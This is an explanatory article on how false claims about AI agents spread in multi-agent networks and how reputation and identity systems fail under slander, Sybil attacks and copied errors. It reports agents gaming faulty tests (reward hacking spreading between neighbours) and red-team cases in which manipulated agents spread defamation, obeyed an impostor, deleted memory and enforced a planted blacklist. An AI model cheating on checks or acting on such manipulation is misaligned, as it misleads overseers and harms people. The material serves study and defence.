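Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of six agents in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. One agent, the fabricator, promoted an invented claim, and the other five were free to judge it. In each of ten rounds, an agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' latest messages, and accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. It then rewrote its private memory as a summary of what it had read and concluded. Any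 agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round.

When Yu and colleagues asked ten models directly about the claims, no model accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a network, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim was between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. The average share was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5, at 35.1%, and highest for Qwen3-32B, at 94.5%.

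These agents had little evidence against the claims, because all 540 concerned invented things that none of the 1,618 background pages on the simulated web mentioned. An agent that reads several articles about an unfamiliar product and finds nothing that contradicts them isn't being very careless if it believes them. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82.4% of the claims that Yu and colleagues had classed as impossible, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible. They accepted claims about commerce more often (98.1%) than claims about mathematics (72.4%), perhaps because new products appear all the time. New agents do too, so models would probably accept a claim about Delta readily.

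Acceptance stayed high even without the loop. When honest agents never published anything, messages, memories and the fabricator's own articles were enough to spread the false report. Using five fabricators instead of one raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%. In tests with two small models, Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator halfway through, and acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point. The fabricator's articles were still on the web and the other agents still had their memories, so shutting down the reviewer would do little for Delta's reputation.

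Yu and colleagues also compared ways of limiting the damage.

| Measure | Started | Honest agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| Instruction to think independently and judge the evidence | At the beginning | 79.7% |
| Label marking the original web pages as official | At the beginning | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim | Round 6 | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent | Round 6 | 27.8% |

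The direct correction probably worked best because it reached every agent, whereas a refutation reached an agent only if it appeared among the top three search results. An engineer who finds the false entry about Delta should fix the wiki page and also send the execution log to every agent that may have read the entry. Even then, some agents may still believe it.

None of these claims was about an agent, but false claims about products have already spread this way outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in China which found that paid services had published many web articles about a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband as a top choice.

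### Averaging the neighbours' opinions

A much simpler model makes it easier to see why one agent can have so much influence. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members each hold an opinion as a number and repeatedly replace it with a weighted average of everyone's numbers:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σ *wᵢⱼ* *xⱼ*(*t*),

where *xⱼ*(*t*) is agent *j*'s opinion in round *t* and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that agent *i* gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

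Suppose the coordinator and the release agent have both worked with Delta and rate its reliability 1, the highest possible score. The reviewer always says 0. If the other two give all three opinions equal weight in every round, their rating falls to (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, after the first round, then to 0.44, then 0.30, and approaches 0. The reviewer has offered no new evidence since the first round, but the averaging rule counts each repetition as if it were new.

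If the reviewer had also averaged, all three would have settled on 0.67. A mistaken agent is much less dangerous if it takes the others' answers into account than if it never changes its own.

Agents can protect themselves by keeping some weight on what they have seen first-hand. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to DeGroot's model in 1990. In their version, an agent gives a fixed weight γ to its original opinion in every round and the rest to the average. The table compares the two rules when γ is one half.

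| Round | Averaging only | Half the weight on own experience |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.75 |

The final value follows from the rule. Once the rating *x* stops changing, it must equal 0.5 + 0.5 × (2*x*/3), so *x* is 0.75. In a group of *N* agents where one always says 0 and the others have good experience of Delta, they settle at

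γ*N*/(γ*N* + 1 − γ).

If agents give their own experience only a tenth of the weight, the rating ends at 0.25 in a group of three and 0.53 in a group of ten. Giving more weight to first-hand experience helps, and so does having more agents with such experience.

Firmness protects a group from false alarms, but it also slows the group's response to real ones. If Delta really did start inventing results last week and only the reviewer has noticed, the same formula would still leave the other two agents at 0.75, because their good experience with Delta is out of date.

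Ratings can also drift when nobody in the group is lying. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models distort the strength of an opinion as they pass it on, each in its own way. Llama 4 Scout shifted opinions downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the negative side. In groups whose members only averaged each other's opinions, the distortions built up into a confident consensus on the wrong value. Groups whose members held on to their first opinions avoided most of this error. Suppose each agent adopts the average of its peers' ratings but reads every rating as 5% lower than the peer meant. A perfect score of 1 for Delta drops below 0.5 in 14 rounds. If the agents keep half the weight on their own experience, the score never drops below 0.95.

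### Stubborn agents in central positions

Language models don't calculate averages when they talk, so these equations may not describe them. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested whether they do, using six models. Their agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suited a request, and reported a probability for each possible answer in every round. One agent was an attacker, prompted to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer.

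The Friedkin–Johnsen equations fitted the discussions surprisingly well, with an *R*² between 0.85 and 0.98 depending on the model and the questions (1 is a perfect fit). They also predicted the last three rounds from the earlier ones, with an *R*² between 0.77 and 0.97. This attack requires no hacking. Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) that the attacker presses its position through the group's normal channels and leaves the other agents' instructions alone.

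How well the attack worked depended heavily on the attacker's place in the network. Abedini and colleagues tested groups of six and measured how often the attack turned agents from a right answer to a wrong one. The rate was 65% when the attacker sat at the hub of a star, where every message between the others had to pass through it. It was 33% when all the agents could talk to each other, and 24% when the attacker was one of the outer agents in a star.

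Many companies arrange their agents in a star, with a coordinator at the hub. Adding more honest agents to a star doesn't weaken the effect of a false report from the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator insists that Delta's rating is 0. Each outer agent puts half its weight on its own good experience of Delta and divides the rest equally between its current rating, *x*, and the coordinator's. Its rating then settles at 0.67, the solution of *x* = 0.5 + 0.25*x*. The result is the same for five outer agents or five hundred, because they don't receive one another's ratings. If they did, the earlier formula would give 0.86 for a group of six and 0.99 for a group of a hundred.

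A coordinator that is merely mistaken also has great influence. Abedini and colleagues show that when every agent in a star network is equally open to others and keeps no weight on its original opinion, the hub's first opinion makes up half of the final consensus and those of all the outer agents together make up the other half. One bad note about Delta in the coordinator's memory could therefore count for as much as five agents' good experience with it.

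Making every agent more stubborn would reduce this influence but also make it harder for the group to agree. Abedini and colleagues prefer to adjust how much the agents trust each other. Their system occasionally inserts questions with known answers, scores each agent on them and gives low scorers less weight in later discussions. This worked in their tests, where the attacking agents defended wrong answers to the same sort of question. It might not catch the reviewer, which could read code very well and still be wrong about Delta.

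### Agreeing on a mistake

Agents that never share their opinions can instead end up disagreeing about who is honest. Suppose 80% of the agents in a company independently conclude that Delta is honest, and the other 20% conclude that it isn't. Two agents picked at random agree about Delta with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so 32% of pairs disagree. Under rules such as stern judging, those pairs can also come to disagree about any agent that helps Delta or refuses to.

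Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, cites a 2018 study by Hilbe and colleagues on how this kind of private disagreement can undermine cooperation. Wu also cites a 2024 study by Kawakatsu and colleagues, who worked out how much gossip a population needs before its members agree closely enough for cooperation to be stable.

Gossip can make agents agree without making them better informed. Suppose two of ten agents wrongly think that Delta cheats, and one agent at a time copies the opinion of a randomly chosen peer. Each copy is as likely to add a mistaken agent as to remove one, so the expected number of mistaken agents stays at two. Opinions stop changing only when all ten agents agree. For the expected number to still be two at that point, the group must end up unanimously wrong one time in five and unanimously right the other four. The share of pairs that agree rises from about two-thirds to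 100%, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent is right stays at 80%.

An engineer who sees every agent give Delta the same low rating should find out how many of them have worked with it. If only one has, the unanimous rating is no stronger evidence than that agent's opinion alone.

### How far gossip reaches

*Gossip Agents* also tests what happens when agents share opinions over greater distances. Its agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error and cannot talk. Each agent rates the others between −1 and 1 based on what it sees them do, then averages its ratings with those of every agent within a set distance. A distance of zero means no gossip, and an unlimited distance means every agent shares its ratings with all the others.

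In one game, 15 agents played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of up to five that changed every round. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however far their gossip travelled. Agents without reputations learned to betray each other. Wu suggests that gossip added little because agents soon met most of the others anyway. This fits the small effect of gossip in RepuNet, where agents could also meet again.

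How widely agents shared opinions mattered more in the second game, Harvest, in which ten agents collected apples from a shared field. Apples grow back only where some remain nearby, so picking too many ruins the field. Agents could also zap each other out of the game temporarily. With reputations, each agent collected more than 110 apples per game, compared with about 50 without them. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the largest harvest and did most to preserve the field, but it also led to the least equal distribution of apples. According to Wu, an agent with a poor reputation could not avoid others who knew about it, so they zapped it repeatedly and it had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains and avoided the inequality.

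Two features of the experiment limit what a company can learn from it. First, Wu's program gave agents points for having a good reputation, on top of those they earned in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying a partner gained an agent 1 point, while the difference between the best and worst reputation was worth 2 points a round, so the agents may have cooperated largely to get the reputation points, whatever their partners did in response. Second, Wu assumed that all gossip was truthful, so the experiment did not include false reports. If the unequal harvests do come from widely shared bad reputations, a false report about Delta should do more damage the further it travels.

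### False facts among language models

Researchers began studying how false information spreads between language-model agents well before networks of such agents were common. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju et al., 2024) examines how someone could manipulate agents into persuading other agents of false or toxic claims. These claims could then persist in stored text that agents later retrieved.

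Most networks inside a company contain no such attacker. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which no agent meant to deceive, but some had read a false passage. Three copies of a model discussed questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality. The researchers gave the passage to none, one, two or all of them as extra information. For comparison, they also had three copies with the same passages answer separately, then took the majority answer.

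Reading a relevant false passage lowered the accuracy of a model working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points. In groups of three where one agent had read the passage, discussion was never significantly more accurate than a vote without discussion, and on moral questions, voting after discussion was 7 to 12 points less accurate. The two agents that hadn't read it could have outvoted the third, but discussion gave the third a chance to persuade them. When two or all three had read it, discussion was up to 24 points more accurate than a vote without discussion for two of the three models tested. So if only one agent has heard the rumour about Delta, an engineer should ask each agent for its opinion separately, but if most have heard it, letting them discuss it may help.

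The misinformed agents disagreed with their peers more often than other agents did, which gave them more chances to change a peer's answer. In any given disagreement, a peer was no more likely to switch to a misinformed agent's answer than to any other dissenter's. Peers also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

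When all three agents had read the false passage and then voted, a one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote didn't help, probably because the others had already given their answers.

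Yu and colleagues' instruction to judge the evidence independently had a smaller effect, lowering acceptance by less than five points. This may be because the agents had different evidence available. Becker and colleagues' agents had one doubtful passage and their own knowledge of the subject, while an agent that checked the claim in the simulated web found messages, articles and its own memory all supporting it. If so, a warning about the coordinator's sources would work best early, before the rumour about Delta reaches the wiki.

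In the group discussions, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two models had confirmed were misleading, so ordinary errors would probably harm a group less. The passages concerned facts and moral judgements, and none described another agent.

### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also influence each other by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents' conduct and involved no false claims about anyone. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

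When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated once the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer checking the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. Cheating varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

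Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. But on a second problem every agent followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task.

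A rumour might have a similar effect even if no agent had seen a cheat. In one experiment, Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of the 68 cheated, though none had seen another agent do it. If agents falsely believe that Delta invents results and that nobody minds, some may start to invent their own. Vaid did not test rumours, so this is a guess.

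Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating much more than rejection did. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. Repeating a true warning made it more effective, just as repetition can help a rumour. But an agent could check the warning by looking at the test, while it can't check "Delta fabricates results" without the logs.

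### Accusations and warnings between live agents

All of these experiments took place in simulations with set rounds. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents with real email accounts, a chat server and memory files they could edit. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

In one case, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, made up an emergency that included defamatory claims about a person, and told the agent to spread the news as widely as possible. The agent emailed its entire mailing list and other recipients. It also tried to post the story on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, but failed only because the site had temporarily suspended the agent for an unrelated reason.

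In another case, an attack failed and the agents shared a warning without being told to, then used it to decide how to act. Shapira and colleagues consider this behaviour positive but potentially risky. An agent that acts on its peers' warnings is harder to fool, but a false accusation can look just like a sincere warning, so a slanderer could exploit this habit.

In a third case, two agents confirmed each other's conclusion while relying on the same source, so their agreement added no new evidence. The coordinator makes the same mistake when it treats the wiki as confirmation of the reviewer's report.

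These cases are evidence of a channel through which agents can spread an accusation, but not of false beliefs about other AI systems, because the targets were people. They also can't show how often agents do this, because the researchers were looking for single examples of each weakness. The channel doesn't seem to depend on the target being human, though, so an agent that will email its whole contact list about a person could do the same about Delta.

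### Moltbook

Moltbook should be a good place to look for gossip about AI systems. It opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) counts more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

However, people wrote or directed much of the content on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a security breach that revealed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The breach also exposed a way for people to post directly as any agent.

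Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate agents running by themselves from those prompted by people. The software behind most of these agents wakes them on a schedule, typically at intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours, give or take half an hour, scores about 0.1, while one that posts in bursts can score above 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and were probably running by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement, and the rest were unclear.

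A security shutdown made it possible to check this method. The site went offline for 44 hours and made every account log in again. The accounts with irregular timing came back first, as expected if people were using them directly. The method still can't show who thought of a post, since a person can write an agent's instructions and leave it to post on schedule. Li traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, such as agents founding a religion, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

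Long chains of retelling also seem to have been rare. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. But claims could spread by copying. Li cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of messages were duplicates of viral templates. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments.

No published study of Moltbook appears to measure what agents claim about other agents and also separate those claims from human-written ones. Several come close:

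- 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Its categories would include an attack on a named agent but wouldn't distinguish it from other abuse, and it did not separate posts by people from posts by agents.
- *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that a small number of accounts produced much of the site's talk about identity, but did not check that those accounts were not human.
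- *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) examined stereotypes, but they were stereotypes of people.

The site's upvotes would be a poor guide for an agent deciding whether to trust Delta's accuser. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) used an AI judge to rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. An agent's average rating was almost uncorrelated with its upvotes (*r* = 0.03).

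Claims on Moltbook may also outlast the discussions they appear in. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments and compared language models trained on them with models trained on the same amount of human-written text. An accusation against Delta on such a site could enter a future model's training text in the same way as the programmers' complaints, even if every agent that first repeated it had since learned it was false.

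## How reputation systems for agents work and how they fail

A reputation system collects reports about an agent such as Delta and turns them into a score that any agent can look up. Gossip, by contrast, reaches each agent at a different time and in different words. The score can correct a rumour by showing agents that have never worked with Delta what others found when they did, but a wrong score can make the rumour worse by changing how every agent treats Delta at once.

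Most reputation systems follow the same five steps:

1. Identify the agent, so that reports about Delta go on Delta's record.
2. Collect reports from agents that have dealt with it.
3. Weigh the reports, for example by giving less weight to a reporter that has often been wrong.
4. Publish a score.
5. Act on the score. The coordinator might give work only to agents that score above 0.7.

An error at one step carries over to the next. If two agents use the name Delta and one of them invents test results, the honest one will still get a bad score, even if every report is truthful and the arithmetic is correct.

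### Turning reports into a score

Suppose an agent has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones. The beta reputation formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, gives it a score of

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The score estimates the chance that the agent's next job will go well. An agent with no reports gets 0.5, because the formula initially treats every success rate as equally likely. Agents in the Reputation Game use the same formula to estimate each other's honesty, counting honest and dishonest statements instead of good and bad reports.

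Delta has 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, so its score is 19/22, or 0.86. A rival then files 20 false reports that Delta invented results, and the score drops to 19/42, or 0.45. The coordinator's threshold is 0.7, so it stops giving Delta work. If the system counts each of those 20 reports as a tenth of a report, they add only 2 to the count of bad reports. The score is then 19/24, or 0.79, and Delta keeps its work.

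The hard part is knowing which reports to discount. If Delta had developed a real fault and the 20 reports were true, with a score of 0.79 it would keep getting jobs that it couldn't do. Discounting helps only if the system already has information about the reporter.

The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with five good reports and no bad ones gets 6/7, which also rounds to 0.86, but 20 false bad reports would lower its score to 0.22. A coordinator should therefore see the counts of good and bad reports as well as the score.

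### Weighing reporters by their own standing

A system can work out its discounts from the reporters' own reputations. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published a method for this, EigenTrust, in 2003, to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with a peer from its good ones and replaces any negative total with zero. It then divides its totals by their sum, so that the trust it gives to all its peers adds up to 1. If *cᵢⱼ* is the share that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, then *j*'s standing is

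*tⱼ* = (1 − *a*) Σ *cᵢⱼ* *tᵢ* + *a* *pⱼ*.

The sum gives more weight to the opinions of agents with high standing. The last term reserves a share *a* of all standing for agents the designers trust from the start, and *pⱼ* is agent *j*'s fraction of that share. A program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a group consists of the coordinator, the reviewer, Delta and a second coding agent, Foxtrot. The coordinator and the reviewer each give half their trust to the other and a quarter to each coding agent. The coding agents divide their trust equally between the coordinator and the reviewer. When *a* is zero, the coordinator and the reviewer each have a standing of 1/3, and Delta and Foxtrot each have 1/6.

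If the reviewer then believes the rumour and moves Delta's quarter to Foxtrot, Delta's standing halves to 1/12 and Foxtrot's rises to 1/4. The damage is greater if the designers trust only the reviewer in advance. With *a* at 0.5, the reviewer holds 0.6 of all standing, and its mistake cuts Delta's standing from 0.1 to 0.025.

Designers can't set *a* to zero, because that leaves the system open to a clique whose members trust only each other. Suppose outsiders give the clique 5% of their trust. With *a* at zero, trust flows into the clique and never out, so the clique ends up with all the standing in the system. If the designers set *a* to 10%, reserving that share for trusted agents outside the clique, the clique ends up with 31%. If they reserve half, it ends up with less than 5%. Raising *a* therefore protects the group from a clique but increases the harm done when a trusted reporter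 is wrong.

EigenTrust also cannot distinguish an agent that has cheated everyone from one that nobody has met, because it replaces negative totals with zero.

### Slander, mutual praise and new names

False reports can raise scores as well as lower them. Two agents that have never done any work can each file 20 good reports about the other, and the beta formula then gives both a score of 21/22, or 0.95. Both now score well above Delta, whose 0.86 is based on real work.

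A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, defeats rules that limit the influence of each reporter. If the system counts the rival's reports at a tenth of their weight, the rival can create more names and file 200 reports instead of 20, which brings Delta back down to 0.45. Limits on each reporter work only when creating a new name takes money or effort.

When new names are easy to get, an agent can also escape a bad record. An unknown agent scores 0.5, so any agent with a lower score gains by starting again under another name. That includes cheats, but also Delta after the slander. The system can discourage this by giving newcomers a lower score. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 10, for instance, lowers the starting score to 0.1. An honest newcomer then needs 35 good jobs in a row to reach 0.8, instead of 3. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that some distrust of newcomers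 is unavoidable when people can change names freely.

### When the model behind a name changes

An operator can replace the model that runs Delta overnight and keep the name. Suppose the new model does only half its jobs well. Delta keeps its 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and the new model has to do 58 jobs before the score falls to 0.6. For most of that time, the coordinator has a false belief about Delta that was true of the old model. The coordinator likewise underrates a better model that inherits a bad score.

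*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, the address where it runs, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour, rather than consist only of a name or payment address. A system that records the version can rely less on an old score after the version changes. If it keeps a quarter of Delta's old reports, the score starts at 0.79, and ten jobs by the new model bring it down to 0.62. If it keeps them all, the same ten jobs only bring it down to 0.75.

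A version number doesn't capture every change to an agent. A new system prompt, a missing tool or a bad note in memory can alter the agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. An operator may also have reasons not to report a change if its agent would lose a good score.

### Copies as witnesses

Suppose 20 companies use copies of the same model to review code. All 20 copies rerun Delta's tests with an outdated library, see the same failures and report that Delta made up its results. The 20 reports come from one mistake, but a search for Sybils finds nothing because each copy has its own operator and believes its report.

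Statisticians who run surveys face a similar problem when they question people who tend to answer alike. If any two reporters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* reports carry about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.8, the 20 reports are worth about 1.2. Adding 1.2 to Delta's bad reports lowers its score only to 0.82, whereas counting all 20 lowers it to 0.45. Even a million copies would never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.25 reports.

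This correction requires knowing which model each reporter runs on and how often the models make the same mistakes. Different models can share errors too, as in the experiment where models from three developers were overoptimistic about the same tasks. Treating every model family as fully independent would still overcount independent reports.

### An impostor and a planted blacklist

An agent can have the right information about someone and fail to connect it with the person it is talking to. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name on a chat server to the name of an agent's owner. The agent checked the account's permanent ID, saw that it didn't match the owner's and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent couldn't see the earlier conversation or its warnings about the account from there, and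 it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its memory files and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

A shared reputation record could have carried the warning into the new channel, but only if it used the permanent ID. A warning filed under the display name would have counted against the real owner.

In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for the server. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the file. The researcher later added a table of "banned members" with supposed offences such as violence, then asked the agent to enforce it. The agent removed people from the server, including other researchers. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

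The agent had no evidence for the charges, and the people on the list had no chance to answer them. A table of banned agents could have the same flaws. If a coordinator consults a blacklist before assigning work, an engineer should give it a record of who can edit the list and have it check new entries against the logs.

### Identifiers and signed records

An identifier protects an agent's reputation only if nobody else can use it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often give agents their own passwords or long-lasting digital keys. Anyone who obtains these credentials can use them, so a log may not show whether the person, the agent or a thief took an action. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that runs it. Existing standards make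 this possible inside companies. This is harder with consumer agents, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

Credentials that expire quickly do less damage if stolen, but an agent needs a lasting identifier to build a reputation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with its task. One answer is to issue an agent a new credential for each job and link them all to one permanent identifier.

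Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Digital signatures partly solve this. A signature shows which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed the text since, but not whether the record was true. The machine that runs Delta's tests should therefore sign the log, because Delta's own signature would only prove that Delta made the claim. It also helps if the reviewer signs its report about Delta. If the log refutes the report, the reviewer can't deny having written it, and the system can give the reviewer's next report less weight.

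Most of this work is still at the planning stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative will produce voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and its research includes ways for agents to authenticate each other. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper by Booth and colleagues. NIST followed that paper in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

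The project begins with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, although companies know least about those. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) reported that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, US agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### A public registry in use

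A public reputation system already exists for agents that belong to strangers, and researchers have measured how people use and abuse it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed draft standard for helping agents from different organisations find each other and decide whom to trust. It runs on blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose past entries nobody can secretly change. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, a reputation registry holds ratings from clients, and a validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

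The system went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two others within days. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on all three blockchains up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
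| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of filing a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000 pointed to a service that another agent could try to use. Some of the rest were names that people had legitimately reserved for later, but an agent that took registration as proof of existence would usually be wrong. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites another 2026 study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little activity.

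The ratings are even less useful. The registry accepts almost any number and doesn't fix a scale, so some reviewers use it for marks out of 5, others for marks out of 100 and others for an agent's income in dollars. The built-in summary is a plain average, and unless the agent reading it selects particular reviewers or categories, it mixes all of these together. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to any target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

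(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The beta formula limits the effect of a single report because each report can add no more than 1 to either count.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack, but a patient attacker could still inflate an agent's score. Most agents have few ratings, and a single 100 would lift the median agent's average to 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. Among the agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70.

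The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this by opening another account. To look for such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first put money into each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers with a common source. Those reviewers may have the same owner, but they might also just be customers of the same currency exchange. Reviewers in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving from agent to agent and giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than honest reviewing.

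Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the ratings flagged as suspicious raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money as a result, and many of the affected agents may never have had a customer.

The design also allows a score to remain after the agent that received it has been replaced. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings are attached to the token's number. The owner can also change the file that describes the agent. A buyer could therefore put a worse model behind a well-rated identity and keep its ratings.

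Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, so that an attacker would have to control about half the ratings to set the score. The registry could also require proof that a reviewer had dealt with the agent, make reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if a rating proves false, and treat accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer. Some services that use the registry already calculate their own scores, but these help only the agents that consult them.

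### What each check can correct

No single check works for every false belief about Delta, and some of the checks make it harder for a new agent to get work.

| Check | Can correct | Can't correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | "This message is from Delta", when an impostor sent it | "Delta invents results", from a reporter with a genuine identity | Links agents to the people behind them and excludes operators without credentials |
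| Evidence attached to reports | "Delta invented Tuesday's results" | "Delta would cheat if it could" | Can expose private work and silences reporters without records |
| Expiry | "Delta is unreliable", when that was true only of its old model | A new false report | Makes good agents keep earning their scores |
| Right of reply | "Nine of Delta's tests failed, so it lied", when a library mismatch explains the failures | A dispute in which neither side has evidence | Takes time that small operators may not have |
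| Direct testing | "Delta can't test database code" | A claim about what Delta did last Tuesday | Someone has to pay for the tests |

Verified identity poses the clearest privacy risk. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, says the subject kept coming up at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people they act for. If a shopping agent uses one permanent identifier everywhere, shops can combine their records and learn a great deal about its user. The agent could use a different identifier in each shop, but then a good reputation in one would not help it in the next.

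Reviewers need evidence that supports their specific claim. A receipt proves that a reviewer paid Delta for a job, but not that the job went badly, so a reviewer who accuses Delta of inventing results needs the execution log. Because that log may contain a customer's code, the reviewer could publish only its fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone edits the log, and show the log itself to an arbitrator. Even a complete log can mislead a reader who doesn't know about the library mismatch.

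Expiry reduces the effect of old mistakes on a score but increases the effect of new ones. Suppose Delta starts with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and the system multiplies the existing counts by 0.9 each time a new report arrives. The table compares Delta's scores with and without this rule.

| What happens next | Without expiry | With expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false bad reports | 0.45 | 0.24 |
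| 20 false bad reports, then 20 true good ones | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 20 jobs by a new model that does half of them well | 0.69 | 0.57 |

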